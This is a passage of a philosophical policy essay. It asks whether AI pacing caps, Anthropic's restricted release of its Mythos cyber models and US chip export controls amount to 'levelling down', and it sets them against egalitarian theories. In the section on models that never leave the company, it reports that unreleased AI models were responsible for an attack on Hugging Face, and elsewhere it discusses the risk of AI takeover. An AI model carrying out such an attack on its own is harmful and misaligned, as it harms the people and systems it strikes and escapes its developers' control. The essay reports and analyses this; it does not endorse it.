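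The gain also depends on customers' starting share of compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If a company already gave its customers a third of its compute, raising their share to 51% would give them about 1.5 times as much service instead of 2.7 times as much.

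Moving compute from research to users is not levelling down, because today's users gain. It only partly redistributes between different people, since most users would live through both periods and mainly get some of their service earlier. The exceptions are people who die or become incurably ill during the delay. Someone who dies in the first year gets better service and loses nothing from the delay, but a patient whose cure arrives six months too late may lose decades of life.

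Gan's question leads to a deeper objection. If a company needs more compute for safety work, it can take the compute from customers or from capabilities research. Slowing research postpones the day when customers get both the stronger models and the chips that researchers were using. In Gan's baseline, if customers would receive more than about 64% of compute on that day, they lose less by giving up some compute now than by waiting longer. The company should then take the compute from customers, which is the opposite of what Larsen and Dean propose.

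The answer can change when research already takes most of the compute, because cutting research compute then causes less delay. Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use every chip freed.

A small reduction in risk could outweigh the lost service. In the earlier example, a ban took 40 points from half the population, while a catastrophe cost 140 points for each pair of people. A cap that lasts one of the average person's 40 remaining years is worth having if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, even without counting the extra service. Larsen and Dean want the delay to reduce that risk, not to reduce inequality.

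### Would the worst off gain?

The freed compute could all go to people who already pay for AI. In that case, the plan would at first widen the gap between them and everyone else.

Gan's model contains no prices, but a simple calculation shows how far they might fall. To sell 2.7 times as much service of the same quality, the company would have to cut its price by 63% if each 1% cut makes customers buy 1% more, or by 39% if it makes them buy 2% more. If customers are already waiting for service they can't get, it may not have to cut the price at all. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing, which Gan cites, that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Businesses with large unfilled orders would probably gain first.

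Poor people would gain directly only if enough compute were left after those orders and sellers competed enough to push prices down to what poor people can pay. They would also need a phone, an internet connection and a model that works well in their language. They could gain indirectly if a clinic or school used cheaper AI to serve them better.

The price of AI would probably fall without the plan, and the cap might slow that fall because research that makes models cheaper counts as capabilities research. Suppose running costs fall by two-thirds a year, as the compute needed for training has, and the cap cuts the pace of improvement to 54%, as Gan's formula implies for the example. Costs would then fall by only about 45% a year, and the extra compute would make up for the difference for only about two years. Someone who could not afford AI until the third year would be better off without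 the cap, unless the cap prevented a disaster.

A cap on research also doesn't force a company to serve anyone. It could leave chips idle or rent them to other firms, and some of its chips may be poorly suited to serving customers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) earlier proposed requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute to outside users, for example 70%, and another 25% to safety work whose code and results they would publish. A company that had to use 70% of its compute for outside users would have a strong reason to cut prices or offer more free access. That rule looks better for the worst off than a cap on research alone.

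The plan would come closest to levelling down if the freed chips sat idle. If the risk were also negligible, the companies and their future customers would lose, and present users would gain nothing.

### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Critics on both left and right suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In a newsletter the same day, he added that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for outside evaluators, work only because serious government penalties back them up. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation, but not rules designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

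David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were worried, and to stop asking for antitrust relief that would let them "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei's November essay also met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

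In October, Sacks also warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover start-ups because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The figures behind the MIRI treaty support his warning. They imply that about 320 H100 chips, which cost around $10 million in 2025, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The threshold would therefore have to rise regularly to cover only the leading developers.

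A company's self-interest is a good reason to check its proposals, but it doesn't show that they are bad. An ordinary cartel harms customers by selling less. Companies that agreed to the reallocation plan would instead sell more of their existing service but improve it more slowly, which could harm customers later.

The 15% cap can protect or weaken incumbents, depending on who must obey it. Suppose a leading company has a million chips and uses 64% of them for research, while a newcomer without customers uses all of its 100,000 chips for research. The leader has 6.4 times as many research chips. If both must obey the cap, the leader has 150,000 and the newcomer 15,000, so the ratio rises to 10. If only the leader must obey it, the ratio falls to 1.5.

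Dean and Larsen discuss limiting the rule to frontier companies, which seems right. The exemption for other companies would have to end as a newcomer approached the frontier. Otherwise, the newcomer could pass the leaders and create the danger the cap was meant to prevent.

### Rivals who do not slow

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals without AI that improves AI.

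If one company adopted the cap anyway, its customers would get more service for a while and could then switch to a rival with a better model. They would lose little, but the world would be only slightly safer. The company's shareholders would lose the most, and its rivals would gain.

The same problem arises between countries. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China.

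Larsen and Dean themselves say that a year's delay is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up a more lasting policy. If governments didn't, users would get better service for a while and wait longer for stronger AI, but the danger might be almost as great as before.

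## Powerful models released only to selected organisations

A cap on research delays stronger models, but a company can also finish a strong model and let only a few organisations use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system or crash it. A company can repair a vulnerability in its own code, but a criminal who finds it first can use it.

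### Who received access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners for the programme of that name: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), six makers of hardware or security products (Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for defence, which included scanning their own code and open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse, and that volunteers often maintain).

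Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to get a head start.

Access widened three times in the next six months:

| Date in 2026 | New users | What they could do |
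|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Use Mythos Preview directly for defensive work |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | The same, after meeting security requirements |
| 21 August | Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Have Mythos 5, the successor model, scan their code and suggest fixes |
| 6 October | Security teams and individual researchers who pass identity checks | Use Mythos 5.1 directly, at one of three levels |

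In June, Anthropic selected organisations for access to powerful AI tools because an attack that compromised their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. But Anthropic did not think any developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

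The August change rested on a distinction between using a model and receiving its results. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a malicious user who can prompt the model may steer it towards an attack, while one who receives only a suggested fix can do much less harm. By then the public could also use the model through Claude Fable 5, which blocked security work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

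Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the October rules. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, Defense Access, and need a paid plan and a government photo ID. The middle level is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and allows each organisation up to 75 users. The highest level covers tests of systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. The US government helps review every application for this level, and the original Glasswing members move to it.

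### OpenAI's version

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to The Decoder, it had three levels in May: a public model with the usual restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the fewest restrictions, for authorised attack tests. Only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the aim as "democratizing AI-powered defense".

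In November, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Cyber, at first only to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's testers used the model to reproduce 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and develop working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity.

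The two companies differed most in the spring. OpenAI withheld only the permissive version of a model that the public could already use. Anthropic withheld the whole model, so even people who wanted it for ordinary programming or biology, and posed little threat to anyone's computers, could not use it. Fable 5 largely removed that difference. Restricting only the dangerous use deprives outsiders of much less, provided the filters work.

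### What the partners found, and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox release, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it. Anthropic does publish counts for open-source projects, which it scans itself. The table sets the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) for 2 November against its May figures, some of which Openwall (2026), a security site, copied at the time:

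| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate of patching, the November backlog would take almost four years to clear, even with no new reports. That estimate is probably too high, since some reports will turn out to be mistaken and Anthropic will have missed some patches.

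The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which found 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and were still waiting.

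*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German check of these figures, explains that the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch. The larger number better shows whether users can get a fix. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

VulnCheck mistakenly treats the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic logged twice. Findings that repeat an already known problem count as withdrawn, and there were at most 419 of those.

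The complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 of the reports Anthropic sent him and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. He rated six as low severity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which announced free scans for projects that want them, describes human checking as the bottleneck.

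AI can write patches too, but people still have to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities and found a low rate of complete repairs. The patches often blocked only some routes of attack or changed how the program behaved. Both models are weaker than Mythos.

### Why restricted access isn't levelling down

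Releasing a model only to selected organisations doesn't fit the definition of levelling down, which requires the gap to shrink and nobody to gain. Compared with releasing it to nobody, restricted release benefits those organisations and widens the gap between them and everyone else. It also widens the gap in access compared with general release, because outsiders lose the model while the selected organisations keep it.

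Organisations with access may even gain from others being excluded, because access is partly a positional good. A security firm that can offer customers a scan by Mythos has an advantage over a competitor that can't, and loses it once the competitor gets access too. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are security firms.

Restriction could still leave a narrower gap in safety than general release, if general release would have exposed outsiders to many more attacks. Outsiders would then be better off with the restriction, so this wouldn't be levelling down either.

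Critics can fairly object to the privilege Glasswing gives selected organisations. Under Rawls's principle, whether Glasswing is justified depends on what it does for people who will never use Mythos.

### Do outsiders end up safer?

Some benefits of a restricted model clearly reach people who cannot use it. Anyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 repairs, whether or not they have heard of Mythos. The same holds for the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. Anthropic found several flaws in it that an ordinary user could combine to take over a machine.

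People who do not install a published patch can end up less safe, because the patch shows attackers a flaw that their devices still have. A large share of real harm comes from vulnerabilities that are already public but patched on only some devices, according to a summary of research by Anthropic.

The effect on the two groups is easier to see with numbers, which here are invented. Suppose a device suffers a breach if attackers use a particular flaw while the device still has it:

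chance of breach = chance that attackers use the flaw × chance that the device still has it

When nobody has the model, there is a 20% chance that attackers use the flaw. By the time they would attack, half of the first group's devices and all of the second group's still have the flaw. When only selected organisations have the model, the share of the first group's devices with the flaw falls to a quarter, but the published patches raise the chance of an attack to 24%. When everyone has the model, the chance of an attack is 40%.

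| Arrangement | First group's risk | Second group's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 10% | 20% |
| Selected organisations have it | 6% | 24% |
| The same, and half of the second group's devices update in time | 6% | 12% |
| Everyone has the model, with no change in updating | 10% | 40% |

Going from the first row to the second lowers the better-off group's risk by four points and raises the worse-off group's by four. If the groups' well-being levels are 100 and 40 and a breach lowers each victim's by 20, someone who adds up well-being is indifferent to the change. A prioritarian who uses the square root of well-being objects, because a breach counts about 1.75 times as much when it happens to someone in the worse-off group.

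This follows only because the badly protected group is also worse off. Prioritarians give extra weight to the interests of patients at a poor clinic with ten-year-old computers, but not to those of a rich firm that neglects its updates.

Sufficientarians ask whether everyone has basic security. If that means a risk of at most 15%, the first group has it in every row, and the second group has it only in the third row. Finding more flaws doesn't help the second group until somebody installs the repairs. Anthropic added $35 million for open-source security in August, but as credits for its models. The credits help a project write patches faster, but they don't pay for a volunteer's review time or a clinic's new computers.

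So far the worst case has not shown up in the data. VulnCheck had tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovered, and attackers had used two of them. On the Open Source Security podcast (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said that the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit was not growing from year to year, although the number on record was far higher. This is reassuring about people who are slow to install updates, but it also suggests that many of the repairs have prevented little harm so far.

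### The case for open release

Supporters of open release want defenders to have equal access. Anthropic's own estimate supports their case, since the programme included about 200 organisations and the company thought hundreds of thousands would need such tools. Choosing organisations by the number of people affected also favours large ones, which can usually afford good security teams already, while a rural hospital or a small water company has more to gain from each scan.

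The usual reply is that attackers would get equal access too. Anthropic thinks releasing a model this capable without safeguards would let almost anyone in the world exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily. Equal access also wouldn't benefit both sides equally, because an attacker needs only one device that still has the flaw, while defenders have to repair every device.

With the invented figures, attackers use the flaw 40% of the time after open release instead of 24%. The second group then gains from openness only if fewer than 60% of its devices still have the flaw, down from 100%. The first group gains only if fewer than 15% of its devices do, down from 25%.

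Open release would let more people find software flaws, but the main limit on defenders is now how quickly they can fix them. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This is a strong reason against open release for now.

This reply weakens with time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The head start helps only through the repairs defenders make before then. Once attackers have such a model, withholding it from a small hospital no longer protects anybody, and the restriction mainly preserves the insiders' commercial advantage.

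Giving people a model's results without the model itself partly meets the demand for equal access. A hospital's software supplier can have its code scanned and receive patches without anyone there needing to be able to write an attack. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's systems need more than scans and patches. Defense Access is open to them if they prove who they are and let Anthropic retain their data.

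### Who chose the insiders

For deontic egalitarians, it also matters that private companies decided who got access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Anthropic's choice of who gets the model affects how safe other people are, including the customers of rejected applicants, who had no part in the decision. So it isn't enough for Anthropic to say that it built the model and owes it to no one, though that would be a good answer if the model were a luxury. A relational egalitarian would object that a hospital or bank needs a company's permission to defend itself as well as its peers do.

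The selection rule is defensible. Protecting code that 100 million people depend on spreads the benefit widely, and a lottery among applicants would probably have protected fewer people. The procedure has also improved. By October, Anthropic had published the evidence required for each level of access, and rejected applicants could reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still judges every application, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

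Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work. That would answer much of the deontic complaint if the body published its reasons and heard appeals. Government involvement alone would not, because a government can favour its own citizens. According to the notices collected beside Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the US government used its export rules to order Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, and the company then restored access, with official approval, for a set of American organisations.

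### Models that never leave the company

Some people in the industry would restrict access much further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. They were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

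Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is partly right, because internal use stops criminals from misusing a model but does not stop the model from doing harm by itself. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which helped persuade Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown.

Internal-only deployment is not levelling down once we count the company as part of society, because the company keeps the model for its own research, including research on stronger AI. The gap between its staff and everyone else could become much larger than any gap between two customers. The policy might seem to be levelling down if we looked only at people outside the company, since customers who would have bought the model lose it, and people who could never have afforded it gain nothing unless the danger was real. The case would become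 a ban, and so possibly levelling down, only if the company also stopped using the model.

Outsiders could still benefit from what the company does with the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and a published proof is available to anyone who can follow it. Mills reports that companies could also sell products for business, science and mathematics while keeping the model to themselves.

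Under internal-only deployment, the company would decide which problems the model worked on. Patients with a rare disease would have to persuade the company that their disease was worth its computing time. A Glasswing partner can at least choose which of its own programs to scan.

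## Limits on chip exports that bind some countries and not others

The United States government uses export controls to choose which countries can buy the chips that the strongest AI models require, much as Anthropic chose which organisations could use its strongest model. The most ambitious version of these controls, which the government never enforced, sorted all countries into three groups.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

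The Commerce Department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, or to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) How the rule treated a buyer depended on the country:

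- **Close allies.** Companies from 18 places, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau.** Officials would normally refuse a licence for China, Russia and the others, as they already did.
- **Everyone else.** India, Brazil, Poland, Singapore and well over a hundred other countries could buy chips up to numerical caps.

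The caps used a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the caps for the middle group convert as follows:

| Limit for middle countries | H100s or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 1,700 |
| One country's ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 in total | 50,000 |
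| The same, if its government gives security assurances | up to 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 40,000 |
| The same, early 2026 | 120,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 320,000 |

An approved company had to meet strict security conditions, and its chips did not count towards the country's cap. Officials set the company's own limit about a year behind the size of cluster they expected the most advanced models to need. The limit tripled in the first year, so a one-year lag meant having roughly a third as many chips as the leaders. American companies with a worldwide approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle country.

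The Bureau's main reason was the risk of theft and diversion, since Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It feared that advanced AI would help hostile governments and terrorists develop weapons, attack computer systems and monitor citizens. It also wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, and to have time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the technology spread.

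The rule placed no new restrictions on apps and online services, so people in middle countries could still have used the strongest models through them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt too. These countries stood to lose mainly the ability to build and host frontier AI themselves.

### What replaced it

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

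The administration then loosened the controls on China in January 2026. A new rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). Officials would instead judge each application, as long as the exports did not delay American customers' orders and shipments of a product to China and Macau stayed below half of those to American customers.

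A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Older licence requirements for other countries also returned. Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies from China or other embargoed countries with the computing power of more than about 760 H100s. The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

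The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

China restricts exports of AI technology too. In August 2020, its government added several AI technologies, including software that recommends content to individual users, to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. They need the licence whichever country the buyer is in, whereas the Diffusion Rule treated buyers differently by country.

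### What the middle countries said

Malaysia had more at stake than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that the new scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

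Singapore avoided open criticism. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a government spokesperson saying the country did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details with American officials.

### A gap that widens

A rule levels down only if it narrows the gap between better-off and worse-off people. Export controls generally widen it, because the leading country keeps its chips and others have to do without them.

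Suppose people in the United States and its closest allies are at 100 with or without controls. The controls lower people in the middle countries from 70 to 60, and people in the embargoed countries from 50 to 40. If the controls do no good, two groups lose, nobody gains, and the gap between top and bottom grows from 50 to 60. A telic egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, could at least say that levelling down removes a gap, but these controls widen it.

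The result changes a little with the baseline. The embargoed countries already faced strict controls before January 2025, so the Diffusion Rule by itself would have lowered only the middle group, from 70 to 60, with the others staying at 100 and 40. The middle group would have moved ten points away from the top and ten points closer to the bottom. The sum of the three gaps would have stayed at 120, which is closer to levelling down but still does not count as it.

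Supporters would reply that these figures leave out security. Suppose that without controls there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that puts everyone at 0. The table shows how far the controls must reduce that risk for each group, and the whole under each way of judging it, to do as well as it would without them. It assumes the full set of controls and groups of equal size.

| Who gains, or which view approves | Risk must fall from 20% to |
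|---|---|
| Leading country and allies | anything lower |
| Middle countries | 6.7% |
| Embargoed countries | 0% |
| Expected sum of well-being | 12% |
| Prioritarian, judging outcomes by square roots | 15.5% |
| Moderate egalitarian, subtracting half the gap from top to bottom | 8.2% |

In the example of a worldwide ban, the worse-off group gained from any reduction in risk and the better-off group bore the burden. Export controls reverse this by placing the burden of the extra safety on the people who have less. For people in the embargoed countries, the losses are fully offset only if the controls remove the danger completely.

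The groups also differ in size. Under the Diffusion Rule, about an eighth of the world's people lived in the United States or one of the 18 allies, and about a quarter lived in embargoed countries. With those proportions, the controls increase total well-being only if the risk falls to about 8%.

The controls look much better if they do little harm to the groups they restrict. If each restricted group lost one point instead of ten, everyone would gain once the risk fell to 18%. A one-point loss may be closer to the truth for ordinary people in the middle countries, who can still use foreign models online, but it is less likely for those countries' engineers and data-centre owners.

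### A lead that buys time

Many supporters of export controls think a lead over China would allow the United States to slow down and make AI safer. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He thinks this advantage matters more than the American lead in research, which is only a few months.

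Each leading American company has a smaller advantage in compute, about 3.5 to one over its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, because extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally. An American company could therefore use some of its chips for safety and security and still keep pace.

The margin is smaller than the nine-to-one ratio makes it seem. In Larsen and Dean's example of pacing, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 19%. If it began with 3.5 times as much research compute as a Chinese rival, it would end with 1.04 times as much. At their proposed cap of 15%, it would have about 0.8 times as much and would be slightly slower.

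So the argument for pacing depends heavily on the export controls, and Parrack lists their possible failure among the objections to it. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from 9:1 to 2:1, and companies' shares of national compute stayed the same, the leading American company would have less compute than its Chinese counterpart. The January rule on the H200 allows shipments to China of up to half the number shipped to American customers. It covers only that class of chip and older ones, but large sales under it would lower the ratio.

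The best defence of the controls is probably that they give the leader time to work on safety, but it holds only if the leader uses the time that way. Neither the Diffusion Rule nor the November rule required any American company to slow down. If American companies use the lead to go faster, the countries held back have given up something for a safety benefit that may never arrive.

### The nuclear precedent

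The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, also binds some countries and not others. It forbids nuclear weapons to every member except the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members accept international inspection. In exchange, the treaty promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

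Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five nuclear-armed states the treaty recognises promised to work towards disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons, and members without them have complained about this for decades.

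The Diffusion Rule offered something like the peaceful half of this bargain, since middle countries could use AI online and host approved data centres, but it had no equivalent of the promise to disarm. One of its aims was American leadership, and its limit for approved companies would have kept them a year behind for as long as officials renewed it on the same terms.

The comparison also fails because no middle country signed the Diffusion Rule, and none can withdraw from the November rule. Countries signed the nuclear treaty, even if some did so under pressure, and can leave it on three months' notice.

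Giving up nuclear weapons also has little effect on a country's everyday life, whereas going without frontier AI may leave it behind in medicine, science and wages. Inspectors can measure whether a power station's uranium is enriched enough for a weapon, but a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same chips. Separating peaceful uses from dangerous ones is therefore much harder for AI than for nuclear technology, which makes it harder to promise other countries access to the peaceful uses. A scheme to share AI's benefits between countries would have to solve that problem.

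### Rank, power and having no say

People can object to export controls without thinking that a gap between countries is bad in itself. O'Neill argues that inequality is bad because it harms relations between people by marking some as inferior, putting some in the power of others, weakening self-respect, encouraging servility and damaging fellowship. He adds that reducing inequality often relieves suffering, but he does not count this as a distinctively egalitarian reason to reduce it, since people who do not care about equality can also want to relieve suffering.

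"Second-tier status" is a complaint about rank, and the November rule makes the difference in rank visible inside Malaysia, where a Malaysian company needs a licence for chips that an American company can import without one. But O'Neill is mainly concerned with people who feel inferior and whom others treat as inferior, and it seems doubtful that many Malaysians think less of themselves because of an American licensing rule.

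His point about power applies more clearly. Within 22 months, officials in Washington set a cap on Malaysia's chip purchases, dropped it before it took effect, and then imposed a licence requirement. An industry backed by nearly $100 billion has to wait for these decisions, and Malaysians can't vote out the people who make them.

Having no say is a separate wrong from being poorer, and O'Neill only touches on it when he accepts that an inequality is unjust if it undermines a fair procedure. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia did not write these rules, and to enforce them it has to ask the United States for the names of the firms importing the chips. Anyone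 may send the Bureau comments until 19 January 2027, but the Bureau does not have to follow them.

Concern about domination can also support the controls. The Bureau first restricted chip sales to China in 2022 partly because it expected security services to use AI to watch citizens without regard for their rights. Someone who objects to Washington's power over Malaysia should also consider the power that chips could give an embargoed government over its own people, who have no vote on the matter either.

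### Is equality owed across borders?

Telic egalitarians think a gap between someone in Kuala Lumpur and someone in California is as bad as the same gap between two Californians. They would find the Diffusion Rule's cap very strange, because it gave every middle-tier country the same limit regardless of population. That limit, 50,000 H100s, came to one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland.

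Deontic egalitarians object to how inequality arises, so they have to ask whether anybody did wrong. Refusing to sell a product is not usually an injustice, and their complaint would be weak if export controls did only that. But the November rule also applies after the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, it can apply when an owner starts renting chips to Chinese customers, even if that owner had no part in the original export. That looks more like governing what foreigners do with their own property than refusing to sell.

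The philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that duties of equality arise only within a state, because a state forces its laws on people and claims to act in their name. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that a state does not owe would-be immigrants the justification it owes its citizens, because it enforces its border against them without asking them to accept or uphold its laws. He could say the same of export controls. But the United States needs Malaysia's cooperation, and Malaysian officials, unlike a traveller at a border, are now helping to uphold the rule.

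O'Neill holds that the reasons for equality apply wherever people can dominate or demean one another, and that they grow stronger as contact grows closer. They do not apply between groups that cannot affect each other, like Parfit's two halves of a divided world. He therefore rejects both Nagel's limit and the telic view that distance never matters. He suspects that John Rawls could resist demands for redistribution between countries only because Rawls wrote so little about domination in his work on international justice.

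This middle position fits the chip trade well, but it has an awkward result. Malaysia has a strong complaint because American companies, chips and rules already play a large part in its economy. A much poorer country with no data centres, to which nobody was going to sell advanced chips anyway, has hardly any such complaint. Its people may need what AI can do far more than Malaysians do, and a prioritarian would put them first, but their claim has to rest on that need and not on equality with Americans.

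## Stronger and weaker AI agents in the same market

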